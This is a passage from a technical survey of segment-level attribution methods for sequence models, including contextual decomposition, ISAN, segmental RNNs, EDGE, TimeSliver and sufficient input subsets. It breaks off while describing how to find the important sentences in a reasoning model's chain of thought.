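| 0.1 from "not" | 0.048 (γ) | −0.124 (γ) |

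The new content is therefore 0.337 in β and −0.947 in γ. If the forget gate carries over −0.45 of old content, all of it in γ, the cell holds 0.337 − 1.397 = −1.06. The two-term formula again splits tanh(−1.06) = −0.79 into 0.21 and −1.00. An output gate of 0.5 gives a hidden state of −0.39, to which "good" contributes 0.11 and everything else contributes −0.50.

CD thus gives "good" a positive score within a negative phrase, while occlusion would give it one close to zero. Replacing "good" with a zero vector would lower the input gate to about 0.61, and with the other gates unchanged, the hidden state would still be about −0.39. The two results don't conflict, because occlusion measures what the word changes in this sentence, while CD tries to isolate what it contributes by itself.

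CD treats every word after the phrase as outside it. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9 at each later step, with 0.6 from the bias and 0.3 from the later words. The cell keeps 90% of the phrase's content at each step, but CD leaves only 60% in β and moves 30% to γ. After ten steps, the cell still holds 35% of the content, while β holds 0.6%. A phrase near the start of a long text can therefore score close to zero even when the network retains information from it.

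### Tests on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews with sentiment labels for phrases as well as whole reviews. The LSTM classified 87.2% of reviews correctly, compared with 83.2% for a logistic regression that ignores word order. A second LSTM, trained on Yelp reviews, was 95.4% accurate.

They first checked single words by correlating each method's scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression.

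| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cell decomposition, an earlier LSTM method | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

CD did best on SST and second best on Yelp. But a regression coefficient is the same in every sentence, so the test favours methods that ignore context, even if the LSTM relies heavily on it.

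The more important tests concern phrases. "Used to be my favorite" is negative, although "favorite" itself is strongly positive, with a regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which shows how the two parts combine. Murdoch and colleagues found the same pattern in other Yelp phrases of up to five words. When they scored parts whose sentiment was opposite to that of the whole phrase, the other methods produced nearly identical distributions for positive and negative parts, while CD clearly separated them.

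In SST, they looked for reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. One such review praises an actress's looks and acting, then complains about her choice of films. They measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when one group does not score higher than the other at all and 1 when the groups do not overlap. CD scored 0.74, the gradient method 0.61, occlusion 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

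These figures show that CD recovers the sentiment a phrase has by itself, but not that the other methods are wrong about the phrase's effect in the review. If a reader already knows that "but" is coming, praise before it may well make the complaint more damaging, and an LSTM could learn a similar pattern.

For negation, Murdoch and colleagues computed the interaction between the two parts of a phrase from their CD scores:

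interaction = CD("not interesting") − CD("not") − CD("interesting")

For SST phrases of fewer than ten words, CD's interaction scores clearly separated positive negations, such as "isn't a bad film", from negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting". Occlusion scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. This comparison rests on plots of the scores, without a summary statistic. The CD interactions had consistent signs across many phrases, which suggests that the LSTM had learned a general way of handling negation.

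### Growing phrases into a tree

CD scores a phrase that someone has already chosen. Each candidate needs its own pass, which takes about as much computation as running the network once, so scoring all 820 segments of a 40-word review takes about 820 passes. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, proposed a search called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds longer phrases from shorter ones:

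1. Score every word separately and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the top-ranked groups from the queue and add them to a tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word on either side.
4. Rank each extended phrase by its CD score minus the score of the group it grew from, and return it to the queue.
5. Repeat until the tree covers the whole sentence.

In one review that the LSTM misclassified, the tree showed a positive score for "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score for a longer phrase about the film not rising above the ordinary. Both scores were reasonable, but the score for the two phrases combined was wrongly positive, so the LSTM had apparently learned a misleading interaction between them.

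Singh and colleagues call the difference in step 4 an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own effect. If "excellent" adds 2 to the score in any sentence, joining it to a neighbour gives a difference of 2 even when the words don't interact. Subtracting the added word's score as well, as in the negation test, would correct this.

To apply CD to convolutional networks, Singh and colleagues also needed rules for other layers. Extending the original rules gave poor results on deep image networks, so they changed two of them. They divided each bias between β and γ in proportion to the sizes of the two parts. For the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, they set the phrase's new share to ReLU(β).

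Suppose a unit receives 3 from the phrase and −5 from the rest, so its output is 0. The new rule gives the phrase 3 and the rest −3, while averaging over orders gives 1.5 and −1.5. Both splits sum to 0, as completeness requires, so that criterion can't be used to choose between them. Singh and colleagues preferred the new rules because they produced cleaner heat maps with fewer extreme values.

Eleven graduate students then used the explanations to guess which of two networks was more accurate. On film reviews, only ACD and CD helped them do better than chance, and the difference between those two was not significant. The students ranked ACD's explanations as the most trustworthy for reviews, but this is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the network, because people may trust a clear and plausible tree whether or not it describes the network.

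### Sorting the cross-terms differently

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) proposed generalised contextual decomposition, which lets the user choose which cross-terms the sorting rule assigns to the phrase. Expanding the two products in the cell update gives 15 of these terms, counting the current word as part of either the phrase or the rest. The original rule assigns five of them to the phrase.

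In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends on "boys", but the network relies on the words in between to determine when to use that information. The original rule moves the phrase's content to γ whenever a later word helps to keep it. Jumelet and colleagues therefore added to β the terms in which the content comes from the phrase and the gate value comes from outside it. In the earlier example, this prevents the loss at each forget gate, so ten later words no longer reduce the phrase's part to 0.6%. It also moves the 0.048 in the table from γ to β.

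They applied the method to a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the correct verb form scored higher than the wrong one for the whole model, for the subject's contribution, and for the contribution of the biases and the starting state.

| Subject and intervening noun | Whole model | Subject only | Biases and starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, then plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
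| Plural, then singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |

The model predicted singular verbs by default and needed evidence from the subject to predict a plural. Plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common in the training text, so the default did not simply reflect word frequency. A search for influential segments may therefore find none that explains a given prediction, since much of the model's preference for a singular verb comes from its weights rather than the input.

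The results also depended on how the method handled biases. Jumelet and colleagues argued that putting the bias first in every order gives it too much credit, so they averaged over all orders. On simple sentences with singular subjects, accuracy after excluding every interaction with a bias was 69.7% when they averaged over all orders and 7.7% when they put the bias first. Their main conclusion held either way.

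### Averaging over the context

Jin and colleagues objected that CD's scores still depend on the surrounding words, and the formula for L shows why. In the worked example, "good" received 0.482 of the candidate content because the earlier state added −2. If that state had added 0, "good" would have received tanh(1) = 0.762.

They proposed two ways to remove this dependence. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps the split into β and γ, but averages the phrase's contribution at each nonlinear function over many sampled contexts. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) averages the effect of removing the phrase over sampled contexts, and needs no access to the network's internal states. In the main experiments, SOC sampled 20 versions of the ten words around each phrase and ran the model on each version with and without the phrase, which took 40 runs per phrase compared with a single pass for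 CD.

The table shows how closely the scores of SST phrases matched human annotators' ratings. BERT is a transformer trained on large amounts of text, then adapted to this task.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| SCD | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GradSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.49 | 0.41 |
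| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |

On the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone matched people's ratings better than CD did. The original experiments did not include this comparison. But this method relies on the model handling fragments sensibly. Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM on the same reviews plus isolated words with reversed labels. Its accuracy on reviews was unchanged, but the correlation for running it on phrases alone fell to 0.09, while SOC and SCD stayed at about 0.55 or higher.

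ACD's correlation on the LSTM was less than half that of CD, even though Singh and colleagues had reported that their new rules made little difference on small networks. Rules that seem to work better on photographs may work worse on text.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard for explanations, since a faithful explanation should differ from them wherever the model's predictions do. They also give SOC an advantage, because people rate a phrase's usual sentiment and SOC estimates its usual effect on the model's prediction.

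### Versions for transformers

CD's original derivation follows the LSTM's gates, so every other kind of layer needs a new rule. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) contrasts CD with a top-down method that works with any architecture and splits a text wherever it detects interactions. SOC also needs no layer-specific rules, and on BERT its correlation was more than twice CD's.

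Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, derived rules for attention. Their method, CD-T, splits each query, key and content vector into β and γ, then computes the phrase's part of the attention output from the β parts alone:

β_output = softmax(β_query · β_key / √d) × β_content

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and γ takes whatever is left of the true output.

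The rule can greatly understate a phrase's contribution. Suppose a position outside the phrase gives 90% of its attention to a word in the phrase. In the first layer, that position's query contains nothing from the phrase, so β_query is zero. All the products are therefore zero, and the softmax over ten visible positions gives each a weight of 10%. CD-T would assign only a ninth of the word's contribution to β. The total β + γ is still exact, but this doesn't show that the division is reasonable.

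Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on a different task, finding circuits, which are small sets of a network's components that produce a particular behaviour. The components here were attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. CD-T reached an average area under the ROC curve of 97% when compared with circuits that researchers had identified by hand for three tasks. It took seconds, while ACDC, an existing search method, often took hours. This is good evidence that the rules can rank heads, but the experiments did not score phrases. The ranking also ignores the sign of a head's contribution, and it covered only attention heads.

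More recent tests of related methods have scored single tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods that divide a model's output among its input tokens. Attention in a transformer multiplies a weight by a content vector, so each method needs a rule for dividing credit between multiplied terms, as it would for an LSTM. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the weight as fixed and gives all the credit to the content. Its variant AttnLRP gives half to each. ALTI-Logit also treats the weight as fixed, but does not trace contributions back through the network's other main layers.

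Each model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and the verb's subject counted as the correct token to find. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always has the highest score and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
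| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The best method varied by model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why, since the architectures share most of their components. The test also assumes that the models rely on the subject. Jumelet and colleagues' LSTM often did not need the subject for singular verbs. If these transformers also default to the singular, a method that gives the subject a low score may be right.

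## Models built to show which segments they use

Decomposition methods need a rule for dividing credit wherever a network multiplies two terms or applies a nonlinear function to a sum, and different rules give different scores. Some researchers avoid needing such a rule by designing a new network that computes a separate term for each step or segment. This usually restricts what the network can compute, and as with rationale networks, the explanation applies only to the new model.

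### Contributions that add exactly

In an RNN, the tanh prevents the contributions of different steps from simply adding up. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, left it out. Their network, the ISAN, reads text one character at a time and predicts the next character. It has a separate matrix W and vector b for each character in its alphabet:

hₜ = W[xₜ] hₜ₋₁ + b[xₜ]

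The current character selects the matrix, which transforms whatever the network has stored so far. The output is R hₜ plus a constant, where R is one more learned matrix. Writing out the recursion gives the contribution of step s to the output at step t:

κₛ = R W[xₜ] … W[xₛ₊₁] b[xₛ]

These terms, plus the constant and a term for the starting state, add up exactly to the output, so a segment's contribution is the sum of its steps' contributions. For example, after "annual reve", the next letter could be the "n" of "revenue" or the "r" of "reverse". The contributions from "reve" favour "r", but those from "annual" change the prediction to "n".

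Scoring every segment takes hardly any extra work. With a running total of the contributions, the contribution of steps a to b is the total up to b minus the total up to a − 1. Contextual decomposition needs about 820 passes to score all the segments of a 40-word review, while an ISAN that read whole words could score them all from 40 contributions.

The sum is exact because the network assigns each interaction between steps to the earlier step. Suppose the hidden state holds a sentiment score and a negation flag. "Not" sets the flag to 1, and "good" adds 1 to the sentiment but subtracts twice the flag. "Not good" then scores −1, with +1 from "good" and −2 from "not". Earlier words can't change the contribution of "good", because κₛ depends only on step s and the steps after it. Skipping "good" would raise the score from −1 to 0, so its occlusion score is −1, even though its contribution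 is +1. The two differ because occlusion includes a word's effect on what is already in the state, which κₛ leaves out.

The contributions are also not unique. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, every W is 0.5, and the output equals the state. A second network could store h + 1 instead of h, add 0.5 to every b to keep the state 1 higher, and subtract 1 at the output. The two networks would make the same prediction for every text, but the last character's contribution would be 0.5 higher in the second. The zero point of the hidden state therefore acts like a baseline, and training does not optimize it for explanation.

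The loss of accuracy depends on the task. The table gives the prediction error in bits per character, or per pair of characters in the third row.

| Text | Weights in the network | LSTM | ISAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 27 characters | 80,000 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Wikipedia, 27 characters | 1.28 million | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| Wikipedia, 729 pairs of characters | 1.3 million | 3.4 | 3.55 |
| Billion Word Benchmark | 44 million (LSTM), 41 million (ISAN) | 1.1 | 1.36 |

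With 1.28 million weights and a small alphabet, the ISAN is as accurate as the LSTM. On the Billion Word Benchmark, a larger and more varied collection of text, its error is 0.26 bits higher, so it typically gives the correct next character about a sixth less probability than the LSTM. Most of the ISAN's ability comes from using a different matrix for each character. A version with the same matrix for every character had an error of 3.1 bits on the Wikipedia text, only slightly better than the 3.3 bits of a simple method that treats the preceding characters as independent evidence.

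The alphabet also has to be small. The best Wikipedia model had 27 matrices of 216 × 216 weights, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 2.3 billion weights at that size. The continuous voltages in a heartbeat recording would have to be sorted into a limited number of levels before an ISAN could process them. Foerster and colleagues leave continuous inputs to future work.

### Summing over every way of cutting

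An ISAN scores single steps, so the user has to choose the segment. *Segmental Recurrent Neural Networks* (Kong, Dyer and Smith, 2015) introduced a model that scores whole segments and also determines their boundaries. It divides an input into segments and labels each one, for instance to group pen strokes into letters.

For each candidate segment, one LSTM reads the steps forwards and another reads them backwards. A small network combines their outputs with a label and the segment's length to produce a score f. The segment's weight is the sum of ψ = exp(f) over the possible labels. The weight of one way of cutting the input into segments is the product of the segments' weights, and its probability is that product divided by the total for all possible ways.

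An input of n steps has 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways of cutting, because each of the n − 1 gaps between steps either contains a cut or does not. The network finds the total without listing them:

α₀ = 1

αⱼ = Σ αᵢ ψ(i + 1, j), with i running from 0 to j − 1

αⱼ is the total weight of all ways of cutting the first j steps into segments. The last segment must begin at some step i + 1, and αᵢ covers every way of cutting the first i steps. This recursion is semi-Markov because it scores a whole segment at once, including its length, instead of moving one step at a time as a Markov model does.

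Take an input of four steps in which the segment 2–3 has a weight of 4 and every other segment has a weight of 1:

- α₁ = 1
- α₂ = 1 + 1 = 2
- α₃ = 1 + 4 + 2 = 7
- α₄ = 1 + 1 + 2 + 7 = 11

Of the eight ways of cutting, only 1 | 2–3 | 4 contains the segment 2–3. It has a weight of 4 and the other seven have a weight of 1 each, so the total is again 11 and the segment's probability is 4/11, or 36%. Replacing each sum with a maximum finds the best way of cutting, which here is also 1 | 2–3 | 4.

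Limiting the length of segments greatly reduces computation. In a recording of 5,000 readings, a limit of 50 cuts the number of possible segments from 12.5 million to 248,775. Doubling the length of the recording then roughly doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. *Exploring Segment Representations for Neural Segmentation Models* (2016) builds such a limit into the recursion. But the limit also changes the probabilities. In the example, limiting segments to two steps rules out three ways of cutting the sequence, lowers the total to 8, and raises the probability of the segment 2–3 to 50%.

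Kong and colleagues tested the network on handwriting from 150 people. When trained on the letters alone, without data on which strokes formed each one, it had an error rate of 2.7%, compared with 5.4% when trained with the true boundaries and 13.8% for a standard method that labels each position separately. The segments it found without training on the true boundaries had an F-score of 99.2%. (The F-score combines the share of predicted segments that are correct with the share of true segments found.) So a network can learn where segments begin and end from their labels alone, at least when each segment is only a few strokes long. On Chinese text, where the task was to group characters into words and label their parts of speech, the network trained with known boundaries scored 95.5% for the grouping, against 95.0% for an LSTM that labelled single characters.

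*Sequence Modeling via Segmentations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) also sums over all valid ways of cutting a sequence into segments, and reports that its model found meaningful segments in text and speech.

These models show how an input divides into parts, not which part determined a single output. The 36% in the example measures how strongly the model favours one way of cutting the input. The segment scores within one way of cutting are summed, as *Frame-Semantic Parsing with Softmax-Margin Segmental RNNs and a Syntactic Scaffold* (2017) states for a later model of this kind. But in Kong and colleagues' network, another LSTM first processes the whole input in both directions and passes on its own version of each step, so the score of steps 2–3 can depend on step 40.

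### EDGE: which moves decided the game?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. One attempt at the task is an episode, such as a game of Pong, and the result often comes only at the end. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, wanted to find the time steps that contributed most to that result. Their method needs only a record of the states, actions and rewards, so it works without access to the agent's network. It trains a separate model to predict the result from the episode:

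1. A recurrent network reads the state and action at each step and produces a list of numbers, hₜ. A small network turns the last of these lists into a summary of the whole episode, e.
2. A Gaussian process turns each step into a single number, fₜ. This is a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar outputs, and a formula called a kernel measures the similarity. EDGE adds two kernels, one that compares steps through their hₜ and one that compares episodes through their e.
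3. A linear layer predicts the result from the weighted sum Σ wₜ fₜ. The weight wₜ is the importance of step t.

Both kernels have the form exp(−½ (a − b)ᵀ Θ (a − b)), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the inputs grow more different. For Pong, EDGE compares the steps with 100 representative points that it learns during training, because comparing every pair of steps across 21,500 training episodes of 200 steps each would be far too slow. It uses 600 points in the other two main games.

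EDGE gives each time step its own weight, and nothing in the model favours runs of neighbouring steps. It penalises large weights but, unlike the fused lasso, does not penalise differences between neighbouring weights. A run appears only afterwards, if several high-weight steps happen to be adjacent.

The weights are also the same for every episode, so step 150 has the same weight whether the agent is hitting the ball at that moment or waiting for it to come back. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore classifies EDGE as a global explanation of the agent's policy. To explain one game, Guo and colleagues suggest adding the steps whose hₜ are most similar to those of the globally important steps. They also tried a version with separate weights for each episode, but it scored slightly worse on their main test.

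A more basic difficulty is that the model may not need the weights to single out any step. Each fₜ is the sum of a part that varies from step to step, uₜ, and a part that comes from the episode summary, v, and is the same at every step. Leaving out constant factors, the prediction is

Σ wₜ uₜ + v Σ wₜ

If v already reveals who won, the model can predict the result from the second term, which depends on the total of the weights, not on how they are spread over the steps. This may well happen in practice, since the supplement to *EDGE* reports that the episode kernel separated wins and losses into two clusters in both Pong and Kick-And-Defend, a football game. EDGE predicted 99.9% of Pong results correctly, but such accuracy is weak evidence that the weights are right.

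### A fidelity test for runs

Guo and colleagues therefore tested the weights on the agent itself:

1. Take the K steps with the highest weights and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded game up to the start of the run.
3. Replace the agent's actions during the run with random ones.
4. Let the agent finish the game, and measure the change in the final reward.

For a run of l steps in an episode of T steps, the score is

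log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max)

where d is the change in the reward and d_max the largest change possible. Lower scores are better, because they mean that a short run had a large effect. The table works out the score for episodes of 200 steps, using natural logarithms.

| Length of the run | Share of the episode | Change in reward, as a share of the maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.5 | −2.30 |
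| 20 steps | 0.10 | 0.5 | −1.61 |
| 20 steps | 0.10 | 1 | −2.30 |
| 1 step | 0.005 | 0.1 | −3.00 |

The test ranks runs by their effect per step, so a run of 20 steps has to change the reward twice as much as a run of 10 to get the same score. This favours short runs. In the last row, a single step with a small effect scores better than a run of 20 that completely changes the result. Methods that scatter their top steps across the episode may benefit, because their longest run is short. If the reward doesn't change, the score is infinite, so any average needs a special rule for such games.

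Unlike masking parts of a recording, the replay never puts the agent in an impossible situation, because everything after the random actions follows from the rules of the game. The test also measures the effect of the run as a whole, including interactions between its steps.

EDGE had the best scores in all three main games for every K that Guo and colleagues tried, compared with methods that included attention, a rationale network and gradients. The comparison with gradient methods is unfair in Pong. They were applied to a recurrent network with input-cell attention that predicted a win every time, so no method could have learned from it what makes the agent lose.

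The researchers also used the explanations to repair agents. They replayed lost games with random actions at the five most critical consecutive steps, and stored any actions that led to a win in a table for the agent to consult. In Pong, this raised the agent's win rate by 2.75 percentage points using the steps EDGE identified and by 1.89 using those from the next best method, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they replayed each game 30 times instead of 10, the gain with EDGE fell to 0.80 points, because actions that win one game can lose another.

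Guo and colleagues state several limitations. They compared EDGE mainly with existing sequence methods, although other methods could perhaps be adapted to sequences. Their fidelity test covers only one run of steps per episode, but an episode may contain several important runs. EDGE gives a single value for each weight, with no measure of uncertainty. They expect games with many players to need a larger model.

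Later methods experiment on the agent as part of explaining it. *RICE* (2024) describes one such method, StateMask, which trains a second network to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. Training keeps the final reward as close as possible to the agent's normal reward, so the critical steps are those where the network keeps the agent's action. Training must also encourage replacements, because a network that never replaced an action would meet this goal perfectly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another approach, HXP, which looks for the actions that mattered most for a chosen condition at the end of a sequence, such as the agent's success or failure.

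### TimeSliver: a sum over short segments

*TimeSliver* returns to classifying time series, and restricts how the network combines segments instead of how it processes single steps:

1. A convolution converts each run of m readings into a list of learned features. Qₖⱼ is feature j of the segment that starts at step k.
2. The network sorts every reading into one of several levels, or bins. Zₖᵢ is the share of segment k's readings that fall in bin i.
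3. For each pair of a bin and a feature, the network adds up the products over all segments: Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ Zₖᵢ Qₖⱼ.
4. A linear layer turns these sums into a score for each class, Σ wᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

The class score is therefore a sum with one term per segment. The term for segment k is Σ wᵢⱼ Zₖᵢ Qₖⱼ, summed over all bins and features.

TimeSliver rescales these contributions to produce its scores. For each pair of a bin and a feature, it separates the positive products from the negative ones and divides each group by its largest member. Suppose one pair gives segment A a product of 0.02 and segment B a product of 0, another gives A 0 and B 2, and both weights are 1. B contributes a hundred times as much to the class score, but after the division both segments score 1. The paper proves that the scores add up to the output only without this division, and only if all the contributions have the same sign.

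The adjustments help on data where the important steps are known. When positive and negative products could cancel, as they do in the class score, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.97 to 0.75 on one data set and from 0.94 to 0.70 on another. The score closer to the network's own calculation therefore does worse on this test, possibly because the test measures how well a score locates the informative pattern, not how much the network used each part of it.

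The table compares TimeSliver with some of its twelve rivals on synthetic data. COLOR is another model with built-in attribution, originally for proteins.

| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb, one variable | SeqComb, four variables | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| COLOR | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

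TimeSliver's lead is largest on FreqSum, where the class depends on whether the frequencies of two bursts add up to more than a threshold. A network that sums over segments is well suited to that rule. The comparison also varies both the explanation method and the model being explained, because the post-hoc methods were applied to a convolutional network or a transformer, while TimeSliver's explanations were of its own predictions.

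TimeSliver's lead is small on real data. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring readings, retrained four kinds of network on them, and plotted accuracy against the share of readings kept, from 0 to 20%. The area under this curve would be 20 with perfect accuracy. For sleep recordings, it was 14.52 with TimeSliver and 14.24 with integrated gradients. For animal sounds, it was 11.35 with TimeSliver and 11.20 with TimeX++. As in the test of TIME, retraining shows only which readings are informative.

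Across 26 public data sets, TimeSliver classified 75.6% of series correctly on average, compared with 74.3% for the next best methods. It was less accurate than other methods on some data sets, such as recordings of movement, where it reached 90.9% and the best method reached 96.4%. In the attribution experiments, it classified 72% of sleep recordings correctly, compared with 78% for an ordinary convolutional network with more than ten times as many weights.

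The user still has to choose the segment length m, but can use several lengths in parallel. On FreqSum, the explanations got worse when m exceeded 10, because all of a long segment gets credit even if only a small part matters. With segments of 10 or fewer readings, an event of 50 readings would appear as dozens of overlapping segments, each with its own score, and the user would have to join them.

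A sum over segments can't represent an interaction between distant segments, and neither can a convolutional network that averages its last layer. *TimeSliver* nevertheless reports 76% accuracy, slightly better than an LSTM, on a task that depends on products of readings from opposite ends of a series. It attributes this result to the fully connected layer after P. A single linear layer could not compute such products, and if that layer does more than a linear computation, the class score is no longer an exact sum over segments.

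### Faithful to which model?

Guo and colleagues argue that built-in explanations should be more faithful than post-hoc ones, which often introduce errors by approximating a network with something simpler. They exclude attention and rationale networks from this claim because those models weight or select the steps first, and the network that follows may use the steps in ways the weights don't reflect. EDGE puts its weights in the last layer, but its recurrent network has already mixed the steps by then, so the weights still may not reflect how the network uses each step.

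What matters is how much of the input can influence a segment's term before the model adds the terms together.

| Model | What adds up exactly | Inputs that can affect one segment's term |
|---|---|---|
| ISAN | Contributions to the output | The segment and everything after it |
| Segmental recurrent network | Scores of the segments in one way of cutting | The whole input |
| EDGE | Weighted values of the steps | The whole episode |
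| TimeSliver | Contributions to the class score, before rescaling | The segment's own readings and its position |

By this measure, the case that a model shows which segments it uses is strongest for the ISAN and TimeSliver. It is weakest for EDGE, because a high weight on a step may reflect information from anywhere in the game.

If people use the transparent model for the actual decisions, it doesn't matter that the model explains only its own predictions. The remaining drawback is the loss of accuracy, which ranges from none for the ISAN on Wikipedia text to a near tripling of the error rate for Sum-of-Parts on photographs.

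If another model makes the decisions, the transparent one is only a surrogate, and the objection is serious. In the sleep experiment, the convolutional network's accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than TimeSliver's, so it was right and TimeSliver wrong on at least 6% of the recordings. TimeSliver's segments can't explain the network's answers on those recordings. Even where two models agree, they may rely on different parts of the input.

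EDGE provides direct evidence of this gap. Guo and colleagues measured how well the weights explained EDGE's own predictions and how much the chosen steps mattered to the agent. They report in the supplement that some explanations did well on the first measure but poorly on the second. A hospital could still use TimeSliver to suggest segments, then replace each one in the recording and run the classifier it relies on.

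## Finding the steps of a language model's reasoning that matter

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this writing a chain of thought. Punctuation already divides it into segments, unlike a heartbeat recording, where someone has to find where each segment begins and ends. Each segment is a sentence of perhaps 30 tokens, and the task is to find which sentences the answer depends on.

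In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues chose sentences as the unit of analysis because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps of reasoning. However, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) warns that sentence boundaries do not reliably coincide with logical steps.

The input also differs from a recording because the model wrote these steps itself. If someone deletes a step and lets the model continue, it may write that step again.

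### Sufficient input subsets

A general method for finding a small set of positions that supports an output comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*. A sufficient input subset S keeps the output at or above a threshold τ when baselines replace everything else, so F(x[S]) ≥ τ. The search works backwards from the full input:

1. Mask each remaining position in turn and run the model. Permanently mask the position whose removal leaves the output highest, and repeat until nothing remains.
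2. Restore the positions in reverse order until the output reaches τ. The restored positions are a sufficient subset.
3. Set this subset aside and search the other positions in the same way, as long as they still reach τ without it.

Suppose a review contains the words "dull and not funny". The model's score for "negative" is 0.9 if "dull" is present, 0.8 if "not" and "funny" are both present without "dull", and 0.1 otherwise. If τ = 0.7 and ties go to the earlier word, the first search runs as follows.

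| Words left | Output if each is masked next | Word masked |
|---|---|---|
| dull, and, not, funny | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | and |
| dull, not, funny | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | not |
| dull, funny | 0.1, 0.9 | funny |
| dull | 0.1 | dull |

Restoring "dull" gives a score of 0.9, so "dull" alone is the first subset. The other three words still score 0.8. The second search masks "and", "not" and "funny" in that order. Restoring "funny" gives only 0.1, but adding "not" raises the score to 0.8, so "not funny" is the second subset. "And" scores 0.1 by itself, which ends the search. Occlusion would have given "not" and "funny" scores of zero, because "dull" keeps the score high without them.

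The search continues after the output first falls below τ because the output can recover. If τ is 0.7, for example, the output might be 0.9 with three words, 0.6 with two and 0.8 with one. Stopping at two words would return all three, although one is enough. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single position from a subset they find makes the output fall below τ. A smaller subset may still exist, because the search tries only one order of removal.

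For 50 positions, the first search takes 1,275 model runs. The positions may be scattered. Most of the input is blank by the time the search reaches a small subset, so the model's response may be unreliable. If the model's output on a completely blank input reaches τ, the method returns nothing.

### Shortening a chain of thought

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of sentences that still leads a reasoning model to the right answer. They deleted sentences outright instead of masking them, and required the remaining text T to score at least 0.8 on two measures:

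- Sufficiency is the share of five sampled answers that are correct when the model receives the problem and T and must answer immediately.
- Attainability measures how plausible T is as the model's own continuation of the problem:

1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full chain)]

PPL is perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. If perplexity is 2 for the full chain, 12 for the bare answer and 4 for T, attainability is 0.8. Without this condition, the single sentence "The answer is 25" would be a perfect explanation.

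The experiments used five models, with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, on mathematics problems from the HARP and MATH-500 collections. The researchers kept correct chains for problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning. They then deleted sentences that revealed the answer and cut each chain to the shortest opening stretch that met both conditions. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, this stretch was typically about 62 of 97 sentences. A set of 62 sentences has 4.6 × 10¹⁸ subsets, too many to test.

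Nikankin and colleagues therefore used a greedy search, guided by a matrix of influences between sentences. The influence of sentence sᵢ on a later sentence sⱼ is

I(sᵢ, sⱼ) = ‖∂(Σ Pₜ)/∂Eᵢ‖

where the sum adds up the probabilities of the tokens in sⱼ, and Eᵢ contains the embeddings of the tokens in sᵢ. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. This is saliency with one sentence as the input and another as the output, and one backward pass gives all the influences on a sentence. The search has two stages:

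1. Start from the last sentence and trace influence backwards. For each sentence kept, add the most influential earlier ones until they account for a set share of the total influence on it. Try shares of 10%, 20% and so on, and stop at the first that meets both conditions.
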